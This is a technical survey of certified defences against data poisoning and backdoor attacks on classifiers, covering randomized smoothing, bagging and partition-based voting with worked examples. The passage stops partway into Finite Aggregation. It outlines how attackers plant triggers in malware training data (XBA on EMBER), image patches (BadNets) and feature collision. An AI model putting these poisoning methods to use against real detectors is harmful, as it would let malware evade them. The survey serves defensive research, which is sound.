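# Deterministic and probabilistic certificates against data poisoning, and the cost of retraining

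## Poisoning attacks and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with a machine-learning model's training data to control what the model does afterwards. A poisoning certificate is a proof that a single prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of training examples. Most methods for producing these certificates date from 2020 or later.

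Poisoning is practical because developers collect much of their training data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways an outsider can insert corrupted data, including putting files on the web for automated collectors to pick up and sending samples directly to a service that learns from its users. An early target was the e-mail filter SpamBayes. An attacker could fill spam messages with words from legitimate mail, and training on these messages would then make the filter give legitimate mail a higher spam score.

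Poisoning can be more dangerous in malware detection, where a detector learns from programs labeled benign or malicious. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) describes an attacker who adds a signature, such as a line of code, to some of the benign training programs. The detector learns to associate the signature with harmless software. The attacker then puts the same signature into a piece of malware, and the detector lets it through.

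In XBA, the explanation-guided backdoor attack of 2021, the attacker creates the signature by setting the most important features of some benign programs to particular values, and later gives malware the same values. Such attacks are often tested on EMBER, a malware dataset of 600,000 training and 200,000 test programs with 2,351 features each, such as the number of sections in a file. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) ran XBA on EMBER, poisoning 0.1% of the training set (600 programs) and altering at most three features per program. An undefended neural network then misclassified, on average, 67.16% of the malware that carried the signature.

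BadNets, an attack from 2017, does the same to images by pasting a small patch onto them. Researchers usually study it on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) or CIFAR10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 3,072 values each).

One response is to search the training set for suspicious examples and delete them. Zhang and colleagues tried four such filters on the poisoned EMBER data. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, caught the most poisoned programs, 204 of 600, but also removed 122,119 clean ones. Another, MDR, removed 647 programs, all of them clean. A filter that works against one attack may fail against another, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented.

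### Two attacks on one function

In the malware example, the attacker changes both the training data and the program to be classified. This is a backdoor attack, and the added signature is its trigger. In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data. This suits an attacker who wants one particular program, the target, to pass but cannot or will not alter it. Goldblum and colleagues describe a technique for this, feature collision, which researchers developed on images. The attacker modifies examples of the desired class until the model's internal representation of them is close to that of the target. A model trained on these examples tends to assign everything with a similar representation, including the target, to the desired class.

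The same notation describes both attacks. Let D be the training set, a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ contains the features of a program and yᵢ is its label. A(D, x) is the label that the learning algorithm A gives to the input x after training on D. This treats training and prediction as a single function of the dataset and the input, the two things the attacker can change. The notation requires that the same dataset always produce the same model, which a developer can ensure by fixing the random seeds of the training run.

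Two sets describe the attacker's power. S(D, r) contains every dataset that the attacker can make from D with at most r changes. π(x) contains every version of the input x that the attacker can make by adding a trigger of permitted size, for example every program that differs from x in at most three features. The prediction on x is robust to trigger-less attacks if

A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r).

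It is robust to backdoor attacks if

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ in π(x).

In the malware case, D is the clean collection, x is a malicious program without the signature, and x′ is the same program with it. The second condition requires a detector trained on the tampered collection to classify x′ the same way a detector trained on the clean collection classifies x. Since x belongs to π(x), a backdoor guarantee includes the trigger-less guarantee for the same r. With r = 0, the training data stays clean and only the input varies, so the guarantee reduces to robustness to evasion, the older problem of an attacker altering inputs to fool a finished model.

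Nobody can check these conditions by trying every case. Zhang and colleagues note in the BagFlip paper that, for a dataset of 1,000 examples and r = 10, S(D, r) can contain more than 10³⁰ datasets, and each would need its own training run. Every certification method therefore avoids enumerating them.

Recent work keeps the basic definition but describes the attacker in finer detail. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set four limits: how many training examples the attacker corrupts, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. They then ask which combinations leave the prediction unchanged. The word "backdoor" still needs care in older papers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses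 the joint definition given above and points out that several earlier works certify a weaker property, which does not cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the input.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

An attacker can always win with enough changes, so a prediction's certified radius is the largest r for which the defender can prove the condition. It is a lower bound on the true resistance, because attacks with r + 1 changes may also fail even though the defender cannot prove it. Each test input has its own radius.

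Researchers compare defences by certified accuracy, which at a given size is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least that size. For example, a detector might classify eight of ten test programs correctly, two with radius 0, two with radius 3, three with radius 5 and one with radius 12. Its certified accuracy is then 80% at size 0, 60% at size 3, 40% at size 5 and 10% at size 6. The two misclassified programs don't count, however large their radii. In the backdoor setting, some inputs have no radius at all, because the trigger alone might change the answer even when the training data is clean. Certified accuracy at size 0 can therefore be well below ordinary accuracy.

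Papers often state the size as a percentage of the training set, which hides large differences in absolute numbers. For example, 0.1% is 50 images in CIFAR10, 60 images in MNIST and 600 programs in EMBER.

Papers also differ in what they count as one change. The BagFlip paper, by Zhang and colleagues, lets the attacker modify existing examples and counts each modified example once. Their PECAN paper also allows insertions and deletions, and measures the distance between two datasets as the number of examples that appear in only one of them. Replacing a benign program with a version that carries the signature removes one example and adds another, so a single modification has distance 2. A radius of 10 on this scale covers ten insertions, five modifications, or three modifications and four deletions. Halving this radius and rounding down makes it comparable to one that counts modifications.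 The certified accuracies in the PECAN paper already include this correction.

Halving makes the numbers comparable only for modifications. A radius that counts modifications doesn't guarantee anything against insertions, because it assumes that the dataset keeps its size. Rose and Oprea (2026) make the same assumption, letting their attacker replace examples but not add or remove them. An attacker who plants files on the web for a collector to find is inserting examples, so the certificate that looks smaller may be the only one that applies.

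### When the data is already poisoned

The definitions describe changes an attacker could make to clean data, but a defender usually has a dataset that may already contain poison and no clean copy. The certificate still works because the permitted changes can be reversed. If an attacker can turn D into D′ with r insertions and deletions, then r deletions and insertions turn D′ back into D. Likewise, if a trigger changes three features of x to produce x′, restoring those three features turns x′ back into x.

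The defender trains on the suspect dataset D′, classifies the suspect input x′ and computes a radius r around this pair. If the attacker made at most r changes and kept the trigger within its limit, the unknown clean pair (D, x) lies inside the region the proof covers, so the prediction is the same as clean data would have produced. Zhang and colleagues prove this formally for PECAN, and the proof takes only a few lines given the symmetry.

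The argument depends on that symmetry. If an attacker can only insert examples, a certificate that covers only insertions would still not cover the clean dataset, because getting there from the poisoned one requires deletions. The defender also needs an upper limit on how much of the data an attacker could plausibly have changed, which the certificate does not provide. A radius of 20 is reassuring only if the defender has reason to think the attacker changed 20 examples or fewer.

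### What lies outside the guarantee

A certificate guarantees that a prediction matches the one the defence would have made with clean data, but that prediction may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' XBA experiment on EMBER contains such cases. They applied PECAN, with a limit that matched the attack, to malware that carried the trigger. PECAN certified the correct answer for 29.46% of these programs and a wrong answer for 2.19%, and could not certify an answer for the remaining 68.35%. The certificates on the wrong answers were sound. They imply that PECAN, if trained on clean data, would have let those programs through even without the trigger.

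The large uncertified share points to a weakness in systems that refuse to answer without a certificate. An attacker can poison the training data just to cause refusals. The PECAN paper suggests a fallback for these cases, such as a human reviewer.

A certificate covers only attacks within its stated limits. A certificate for one-pixel triggers gives no guarantee against a BadNets patch of 8 × 8 pixels, however few training images the attacker poisoned. Certificates also do not cover an attacker who controls the training process and can replace the code or the finished model. A certificate does not show whether anyone has poisoned the data, and detecting a backdoor in a finished model requires separate methods.

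### Certain and probable certificates

A certification method is model-agnostic if it assumes nothing about how the learning algorithm A works inside, so the defender can use a neural network, a decision tree or any other learner. Other methods rely on the structure of one kind of learner and work only for that kind.

Certificates also differ in the strength of their proof. A deterministic certificate is certain to hold if its assumptions do. Partition voting gives deterministic certificates because a fixed rule divides the training data into parts, one model is trained on each part, and the defender counts the models' votes exactly. A probabilistic certificate may be wrong with a small stated probability, because it rests on a random sample of trained models. Most probabilistic certificates use randomized smoothing, which returns the label predicted most often when the data or the input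 is randomly changed. The defender has to estimate from a sample how often each label is predicted, because there are far too many random datasets to train on them all. For example, drawing k examples from n with replacement allows nᵏ different draws.

The estimate works like estimating the bias of a coin. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and ten tosses all give heads. Small values of p are then hard to believe, although p could still be less than 1. A coin with p = 0.4 would give ten heads in a row about once in 10,000 trials. To get a lower bound on p, we choose a failure probability α, say 0.001, and find the value of p at which the probability of getting at least as many heads as we observed is exactly α. For ten heads out of ten, we solve p¹⁰ = 0.001, which gives p ≈ 0.501. A coin with a smaller p would produce such a run less than once in 1,000 trials. We can therefore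 state that p is at least 0.501, using a procedure that is wrong at most once in 1,000 uses.

This is the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. If all N tosses give heads, the bound is α^(1/N). If only some do, the equation has no such simple solution, and software finds the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard family of probability curves on the interval from 0 to 1. With α = 0.001, the results for a few cases are:

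| Tosses | Heads | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9993 |

Each sample in a probabilistic poisoning certificate requires a complete training run. The defender draws a random version of the dataset, trains a model on it and uses the model to classify the program. Ten models that all classify it as malicious barely establish that "malicious" is the majority classification, which is why the ensembles in this literature are large. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 models at α = 0.001 in most of their BagFlip experiments. Rose and Oprea, at the same α, trained 1,000 for CIFAR10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

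With more than two labels, the defender needs bounds for several frequencies and has to split α among them. The BagFlip procedure divides α by the number of labels, so for ten labels and 1,000 unanimous models the bound drops slightly, from 0.993 to 0.991. This bound applies only to the data the defender holds. To get a radius, the defender must still prove that r changed examples cannot push the winning label's frequency below the runner-up's.

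## Random training sets and votes over many models, 2020 to 2021

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against evasion, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) made it popular. To classify an image with a trained model, the defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the model gives most often. A small alteration to the original image barely affects the distribution of its noisy copies, so it shifts the vote only slightly and can't change the label if the majority is large enough.

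In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the randomized smoothing proof works for any function that takes an input and returns a label. This includes the combined training and prediction function A(D, x), so a defender can add noise to the training set D instead of to an image. The majority label over many noisy versions of D then resists small changes to D. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) proposed the same step in the same month, February 2020, in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) followed in March with *RAB*.

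Each vote requires a complete training run, whereas a noisy image takes only one pass through a trained network. But the trained models don't depend on the input x, so in principle the defender can reuse them for the next input.

### The Neyman-Pearson argument

Counting votes gives the defender a lower bound on the winning label's share when the noise is added to D. A certificate also needs a bound on that label's share when the noise is added to the attacker's dataset D′, which the defender has never seen. This second bound comes from a statistical lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933.

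Take a toy dataset of three programs, each with the label benign or malicious. The defender makes a random version of it by flipping each label independently with probability 0.2. The attacker has changed the label of the first program. The other two labels are the same in D and D′, so only the first label in a random version gives any clue as to which dataset it came from. The eight possible versions therefore fall into two groups:

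| First label in the random version | Probability starting from D | Probability starting from D′ |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The attacker's label | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose that models trained on random versions of D classify x as malicious with probability 0.9. We don't know which versions lead to these votes, so we assume the worst case, in which as many as possible come from the first group, the versions that are common under D and rare under D′. This group has probability 0.8 under D but only 0.2 under D′. The remaining 0.1 must come from the second group, whose versions are four times as likely under D′ as under D, so it becomes 0.4. The probability of a "malicious" vote under D′ is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, whatever the learning algorithm does, and the majority vote is still "malicious".

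With a share of 0.85, the same calculation gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so there is no certificate. The share must exceed 0.875. If the attacker changes two labels, the outcomes fall into three groups, according to whether two, one or neither of those labels match the original. The groups have probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 under D, and the same values in reverse order under D′. A share of 0.9 under D then guarantees a share of only 0.30 under D′, and a certificate requires a share above 0.969.

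Stronger noise makes D and D′ harder to tell apart, which lowers these thresholds. If the defender flips each label with probability 0.4, a share of 0.667 is enough for one changed label and 0.70 for two. But models trained with about 40% of labels flipped are much less likely to agree. Every method that adds noise to the data must balance these two effects.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the worst case in general terms as a model that gives the winning label to the random versions of the data that are likely around the clean data and unlikely around the altered data. A certificate that uses only the vote share has to allow for this model, even if no real learning algorithm would produce it, so the certificate can't be any larger.

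Real datasets are computationally difficult because the number of possible versions grows exponentially with the number of entries d. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) solves this for random flips by grouping all versions with the same ratio of probabilities, as in the table above, which gives at most (d + 1)² groups. This shortcut depends on simple noise. Rose and Oprea point out that changing the noise or the attacker's limits generally means working out a new certificate by hand.

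Weber and colleagues explain the argument as a guessing game in which someone sees one random version and has to guess whether it came from D or D′. The harder the guess, the less the vote can differ between the two. If the noise never turns D and D′ into the same version, the guess is always right and no certificate is possible. For example, noise spread evenly over an interval of width 1 can't hide a shift of more than 1.

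### Flipped labels and linear models

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the idea to an attacker who changes only labels, for example by marking spam as legitimate mail. The defender flips each of the n labels with probability q. If p is the winning label's share and there are two classes, the prediction is safe against r changed labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

The formula is convenient but conservative. In the toy example, with q = 0.2, it requires a share of about 0.950 to cover one changed label, while the exact argument requires 0.875. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the exact calculation certifies about twice as many changed labels, though it requires a lot of computation beforehand.

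A large radius requires a value of p extremely close to 1. With q = 0.1, if 1,000 models all vote the same way, the lower bound on p at α = 0.001 is 0.993, which covers only one changed label. To cover 65 changed labels, the defender would have to show that 1 − p is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would require training an infeasible number of models.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the learning algorithm to linear least squares, which fits a weighted sum of the features to labels coded as 0 and 1. The output for a new input x then has the form

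w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where the yᵢ are the training labels and the weights wᵢ depend only on the features of the training examples and of x. The prediction is 1 if the sum is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Flipping labels at random leaves the weights as they were, so a new draw requires a new sum but no new training.

The linear form removes the need for random draws. The sum consists of independent random terms, so the Chernoff bound, which limits how often such a sum strays far from its average, can be used to calculate a lower bound on p. The certificate is therefore deterministic, with no failure probability, even though it comes from randomized smoothing. New inputs require no retraining. The defender computes one matrix from the training features, stores it, and multiplies it by the features of each new input. The extra computation per prediction grows in proportion to n.

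In return, the defender has to use a linear model on features that don't depend on the suspect labels, because otherwise changing a label would also change the weights. For MNIST 1/7, a subset of MNIST with 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues took the features from a network they trained on the other eight digits. The smoothed classifier reached 94.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

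The method did well on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. It used features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, with the dog and fish pictures removed. A fairly crude attack on an undefended model could change the prediction on more than 99% of the test images with at most 23 changed labels. The smoothed classifier, with q = 0.0001, had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 changed labels. On CIFAR10, with features learned without labels and q = 0.12, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 changed labels and stayed above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, up to 427.

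Weaker noise often gave better certificates on the harder datasets, because stronger noise made the votes little better than chance. But below q = 0.0001, the values of p were so close to 1 that computing them took too long, even with high-precision software.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also defends against attacks that alter images but not labels, because a mismatched image has the same effect as a mismatched label. The certificate doesn't establish this, because its proof assumes that the weights stay the same, and altering a training image changes them.

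### Noise on the features

Wang and colleagues address backdoor attacks, where the attacker may change training images, labels and the test image. They treat these as one list of entries. Each entry keeps its value with probability β and otherwise takes one of the other possible values at random. The radius is the total number of entries in the list that the attacker may change. Later papers call this method FeatFlip.

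In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues drew 100 training images from MNIST 1/7, reduced every pixel to black or white, and trained 10,000 two-layer networks with β = 0.9 and α = 0.001. Certified accuracy on 1,000 test images was 36% at a radius of two entries. That radius doesn't cover even the smallest standard backdoor attack, which changes three entries by altering one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach worked in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors. They also noted that the 10,000 networks could serve any number of test images.

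RAB uses Gaussian noise. The defender adds it to the features of every training example, trains a model, and repeats this N times. Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to the features of example i and ‖δᵢ‖ its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the winning label's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

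√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46. If the attacker adds a pattern of the same length ‖δ‖ to each of r examples, the left side is √r · ‖δ‖, so the largest permitted length shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.

Models trained only on noisy images perform badly on clean test images. Adding fresh noise to each test image would fix this but weaken the certificate. Weber and colleagues instead hash each trained model's file to get a number that depends on every bit of it, and use this number as the seed for one noise vector. They store the vector with the model and add it to every test image. The same training data then always leads to the same model, test noise and answer, so the noise is part of the function A(D, x) and the proof applies unchanged.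 On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

To keep the training affordable, Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on a small part of each dataset. For MNIST this was 0.1% of the training set, or 60 images. They tested patterns of length 0.1, and only on test images for which the attack had succeeded against an ordinary model. With a one-pixel pattern the results were:

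| Dataset | Share of training data used | Models | Ordinary accuracy without attack | RAB accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 1% | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 15.9% |

RAB classified more of the attacked images correctly than it could certify. It classified 41.2% correctly on MNIST and 42.9% on CIFAR10. A filter that clusters the network's internal activations offers no guarantee, and it classified 64.3% correctly on MNIST and 31.4% on CIFAR10.

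The RAB certificate is narrower than the definition of backdoor robustness in the previous section. It compares two predictions on the same test image, which contains the trigger. In one case the training images contain the attacker's patterns and in the other they don't, but the attacker's labels are present in both. The certificate therefore shows that the patterns in the training images didn't change the prediction. The wrong labels could still have changed it, and the model might have given a different answer without the trigger. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who flips labels can still get past RAB.

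They also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no repeated training because it has no training phase. It finds the K training examples most similar to x and returns their majority label. If the distances are rounded to a limited number of levels, the vote share under Gaussian noise can be calculated exactly, so, as with least squares, the certificate needs no sampling and has no failure probability. With K = 3, the classifier certified 36.4% of attacked e-mails on Spambase, a spam dataset with 57 features per message, against a trigger in one feature. On raw images, it certified only 0.8% on MNIST and 1.8% on CIFAR10.

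### Why noise on every example gives small radii

The defender doesn't know which training examples the attacker has changed, so every example needs enough noise to hide a possible change. Noise strong enough to hide the replacement of a whole image would also hide the content of the clean images, so the models would learn very little and rarely agree.

With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous models, the right side of the RAB condition is about 1.23. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. RAB then covers one training image with such a pixel but not two, because two such changes have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. Turning an 8 × 8 patch from black to white is a change of length 8, far beyond this radius. For the faint patterns of length 0.1 in the experiments, the same radius covers about 150 images.

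Certificates from random flips can also be too small to cover the replacement of a single training image. If the defender flips each black-or-white pixel and each label with probability 0.3, and all 1,000 models agree, the exact Neyman-Pearson calculation certifies the prediction against up to nine changed entries. Replacing one MNIST image can change 785 entries, the 784 pixels and the label.

Noise does have an advantage against tiny changes to a large part of the data. The RAB radius of 1.23 covers a pattern of length 0.1 in all 60 MNIST images used for fine-tuning, since √60 × 0.1 is about 0.77. A method that relies on most examples being clean can't certify anything in that case. But an attacker who uploads files can usually replace their whole content, so it matters how many arbitrarily changed examples the certificate covers.

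### The bagging certificate

The defender can leave most examples out of each model's training data instead of altering every example slightly. Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996 to improve accuracy, trains each base model on a bag of k examples drawn at random from the training set, with replacement, and takes a majority vote. Researchers proposed it as a defence against poisoning in 2011, but without a proof. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) gave a proof that holds for any learning algorithm.

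Suppose the attacker modifies r of the n examples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n. The k draws are independent, so the whole bag misses them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. The probability that the bag contains at least one modified example, a hit, is

h = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ.

Now draw the same k positions from the clean dataset D and from the attacker's dataset D′. If the bag misses the modified examples, both draws give the same bag, the same model and the same vote. Only a hit can change a vote. In the worst case, every hit turns a vote for the winning label into a vote against it, and the winning label's share falls from p to p − h. With two classes, the winner keeps its majority as long as p − h > ½. The certificate therefore holds for every r that satisfies

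1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ < p − ½,

where p is the lower bound on the vote share.

This is the Neyman-Pearson argument with three groups of bags. Some bags can come only from D, because they contain an original example that the attacker replaced. Some can come only from D′, and the rest are equally likely under both. The worst-case model votes for the winner on every bag in the first group and against it on every bag in the second.

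For example, take n = 60,000, k = 100, α = 0.001 and 1,000 models that all classify x as malicious. The lower bound on the vote share is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931, so the probability of a hit has to stay below 0.4931. This means that

(1 − r/60,000)¹⁰⁰ > 0.5069,

r < 60,000 × (1 − 0.5069^(1/100)) ≈ 406.3.

The certified radius is 406 examples. The probability that a bag contains a poisoned example is 0.4929 at r = 406 and 0.4937 at r = 407, which is just over the limit. The certificate assumes that every model trained on such a bag votes as the attacker wishes. Jia and colleagues divide α between the two classes, which lowers the radius to 405.

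The size of the bag matters much more than the number of models. Even if the defender knew that p was exactly 1, the probability of a hit would have to stay below ½, which limits the radius to 414 for k = 100. The table gives the radius for 1,000 unanimous models, and this upper limit, for several bag sizes with n = 60,000:

| Bag size k | Radius with 1,000 unanimous models | Radius if p were exactly 1 |
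|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,343 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 406 | 414 |
| 500 | 81 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 41 |

Real ensembles are rarely unanimous. If 900 of the 1,000 models agree, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius for k = 100 falls to roughly 275. Small bags give large radii only if models trained on so few examples still agree with each other and predict the correct label. The value of α has little effect, and reducing it to 0.0001 lowers the radius in the worked case from 406 to 403.

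The full theorem also covers insertions and deletions, and more than two classes. Jia and colleagues count the smallest number of modifications, insertions and deletions that turns one dataset into the other. In the worked case, the radius is 413 if the attacker can only insert examples and 2,516 if they can only delete them. Deletions do much less damage because they produce no new bags that could vote for another label. If the attacker can mix all three, the radius is still 406, because using only modifications is the worst case at this size. Unlike the certificates from methods that add noise, this one covers an attacker who plants extra files for a collector to find.

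Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved without assumptions about the learning algorithm. For any larger radius, they construct an algorithm with the same vote shares and a poisoned dataset for which the prediction changes or ends in a tie. This algorithm is artificial, and one bad example in a bag of 100 may well leave a real network's vote unchanged, so a bagged ensemble can probably withstand more poisoning than its certificate guarantees.

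The proof assumes that the attacker does not change the test input x, so the certificate covers only attacks without a trigger. A model trained on a bag with no poisoned examples votes on x as a clean model would, but its vote may change if the attacker adds a trigger to x.

### Bagging in experiments

Jia and colleagues tested bagging on the full MNIST and CIFAR10 training sets, with 1,000 models and α = 0.001. On MNIST, with k = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples.

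Larger bags gave better accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. This tradeoff is worse on CIFAR10, where a network learns little from a few dozen photographs. Jia and colleagues used bags of k = 500 examples there by default, against 30 on MNIST. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR10 improved considerably when they took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained the base models on bags of 100. However, the certificate then assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

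Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with the method of Wang and colleagues, using flips with probability 0.3, and with a 2019 method based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence training. They ran this comparison on the smaller MNIST 1/7 because the older methods train every model on the whole dataset. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging with k = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, and both older methods had 0%.

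For Wang's method, this result follows from the unit of measurement. Jia and colleagues divided its radius by 785 to convert entries into whole examples, so covering 50 examples would require a radius of 39,250 entries. The comparison therefore favours bagging against an attacker who replaces whole images, but it doesn't show which method is better against one who changes a few pixels.

Bagging also reduces the computation needed for training. On MNIST, a thousand models with bags of 100 examples process 100,000 examples in one pass over their data, compared with 60,000 for a single ordinary model and 60 million for a thousand models trained on noisy copies of the full dataset. On CIFAR10, a thousand models with bags of 500 process 500,000 examples, ten times as many as one ordinary model. The thousand runs are independent, so a defender with enough machines can do them all at once.

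Training a new ensemble for each test image would still have been far too slow, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models once per setting and used them for all 10,000 test images. They divided α among the images so that all the certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

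## Fixed partitions and certain vote counts, 2020 to 2023

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) removed the sampling error that gives bagging certificates their failure probability. They trained one model on each part of a fixed partition of the training set, so the votes come from every model in the ensemble rather than a sample of them.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, has four steps:

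1. The defender chooses the number of partitions, N, and a hash function, which turns any training example into a whole number.
2. Each example goes to the partition given by the remainder when its number is divided by N. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. With N = 1,000, an image whose pixel values add up to 27,418 goes to partition 418.
3. The defender trains one base model on each partition.
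4. To classify an input x, all N models vote and the label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

The certified radius is half the winner's lead, rounded down. If the winning label has v₁ votes and another label has v₂, the radius against that label is

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the other label and 0 if it would go to the winner. With more than two labels, the defender takes the smallest r.

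Suppose the poisoned dataset D′ differs from the clean dataset D by r insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one partition, so at most r partitions differ between D and D′. The other partitions contain the same examples, so they produce the same models and votes. At worst, each of the r affected models switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2r, and by the definition of r the winner still wins.

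For example, suppose the 600,000 EMBER training programs are split into 1,000 partitions of about 600 each. If 720 models classify a program as malicious and 280 as benign, and ties go to "benign", the radius is ⌊(720 − 280 − 1)/2⌋ = 219. After 219 votes switch, the count is 501 to 499, and one more switch produces a tie, which changes the result to "benign". The certificate covers 219 insertions or deletions but only 109 modifications, because a modified program can move from one partition to another and affect two votes.

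### What the proof assumes

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead put the first 600 programs in the file into partition 1, the next 600 into partition 2 and so on, an attacker could change every partition by inserting one program at the top, which would shift all the others.

The same partition must also always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition before training and fix the random seed to the partition's number. They use a different seed for each partition because models trained with the same seed made more similar errors. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, distinct seeds raised accuracy from 95.33% to 95.85%.

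No information may pass between partitions during training, and this condition is easy to break by accident. Levine and Feizi started from published training code that rescaled every image with constants computed from the whole training set, even when training on a small subset. One poisoned image would therefore have slightly altered every model, so they computed the constants separately for each partition.

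The hash doesn't need to be secret. An attacker who knows that the rule sums the pixel values can send an image to any partition by brightening a few pixels, but the proof already assumes the worst placement, in which every poisoned example reaches a different partition whose model votes for the winner. Putting a thousand poisoned examples into one partition gains the attacker only one vote. However, the defender must fix the rule without looking at the data. If the defender tried several hash functions on the collected data and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, poisoned examples could change which function was chosen and so rearrange every partition.

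As with bagging, the certificate doesn't cover triggers.

### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%:

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of the ensemble | Average accuracy of one base model | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
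|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

More partitions raise the largest possible radius, which is about N/2, but leave less data for each model. This trade-off works well on MNIST, where models trained on about 20 digits each are wrong half the time, but an ensemble of 3,000 is right on 93% of the test images. On CIFAR10, with 1,000 models, each gets only 50 photographs, which are too few to learn from, and the ensemble is wrong on more than half of the clean test images.

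The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then trust the images, so every model can learn from all of them without labels and then use only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR10 with 1,000 partitions, this variant had an ordinary accuracy of 89.02%. Its certified accuracy was 50% at 392 flipped labels, while the linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues was at 50% with 175. On MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, with one vote per label. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then counted the 13,007 labels as votes on which cluster was the 1s. The classifier was correct on 95.5% of the test images, and all of these correct predictions were certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total.

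### Finite Aggregation

DPA assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner, but the models trained on some partitions already vote for another label. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets a larger radius by using each example to train several models and checking how those particular models vote.

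Their hash divides the data into N × d small parts instead of N. A second fixed rule sends each part to d of the N × d models. Every model therefore receives d parts, or 1/N of the data, as in DPA. One example reaches d models, which is still 1/N of the ensemble.

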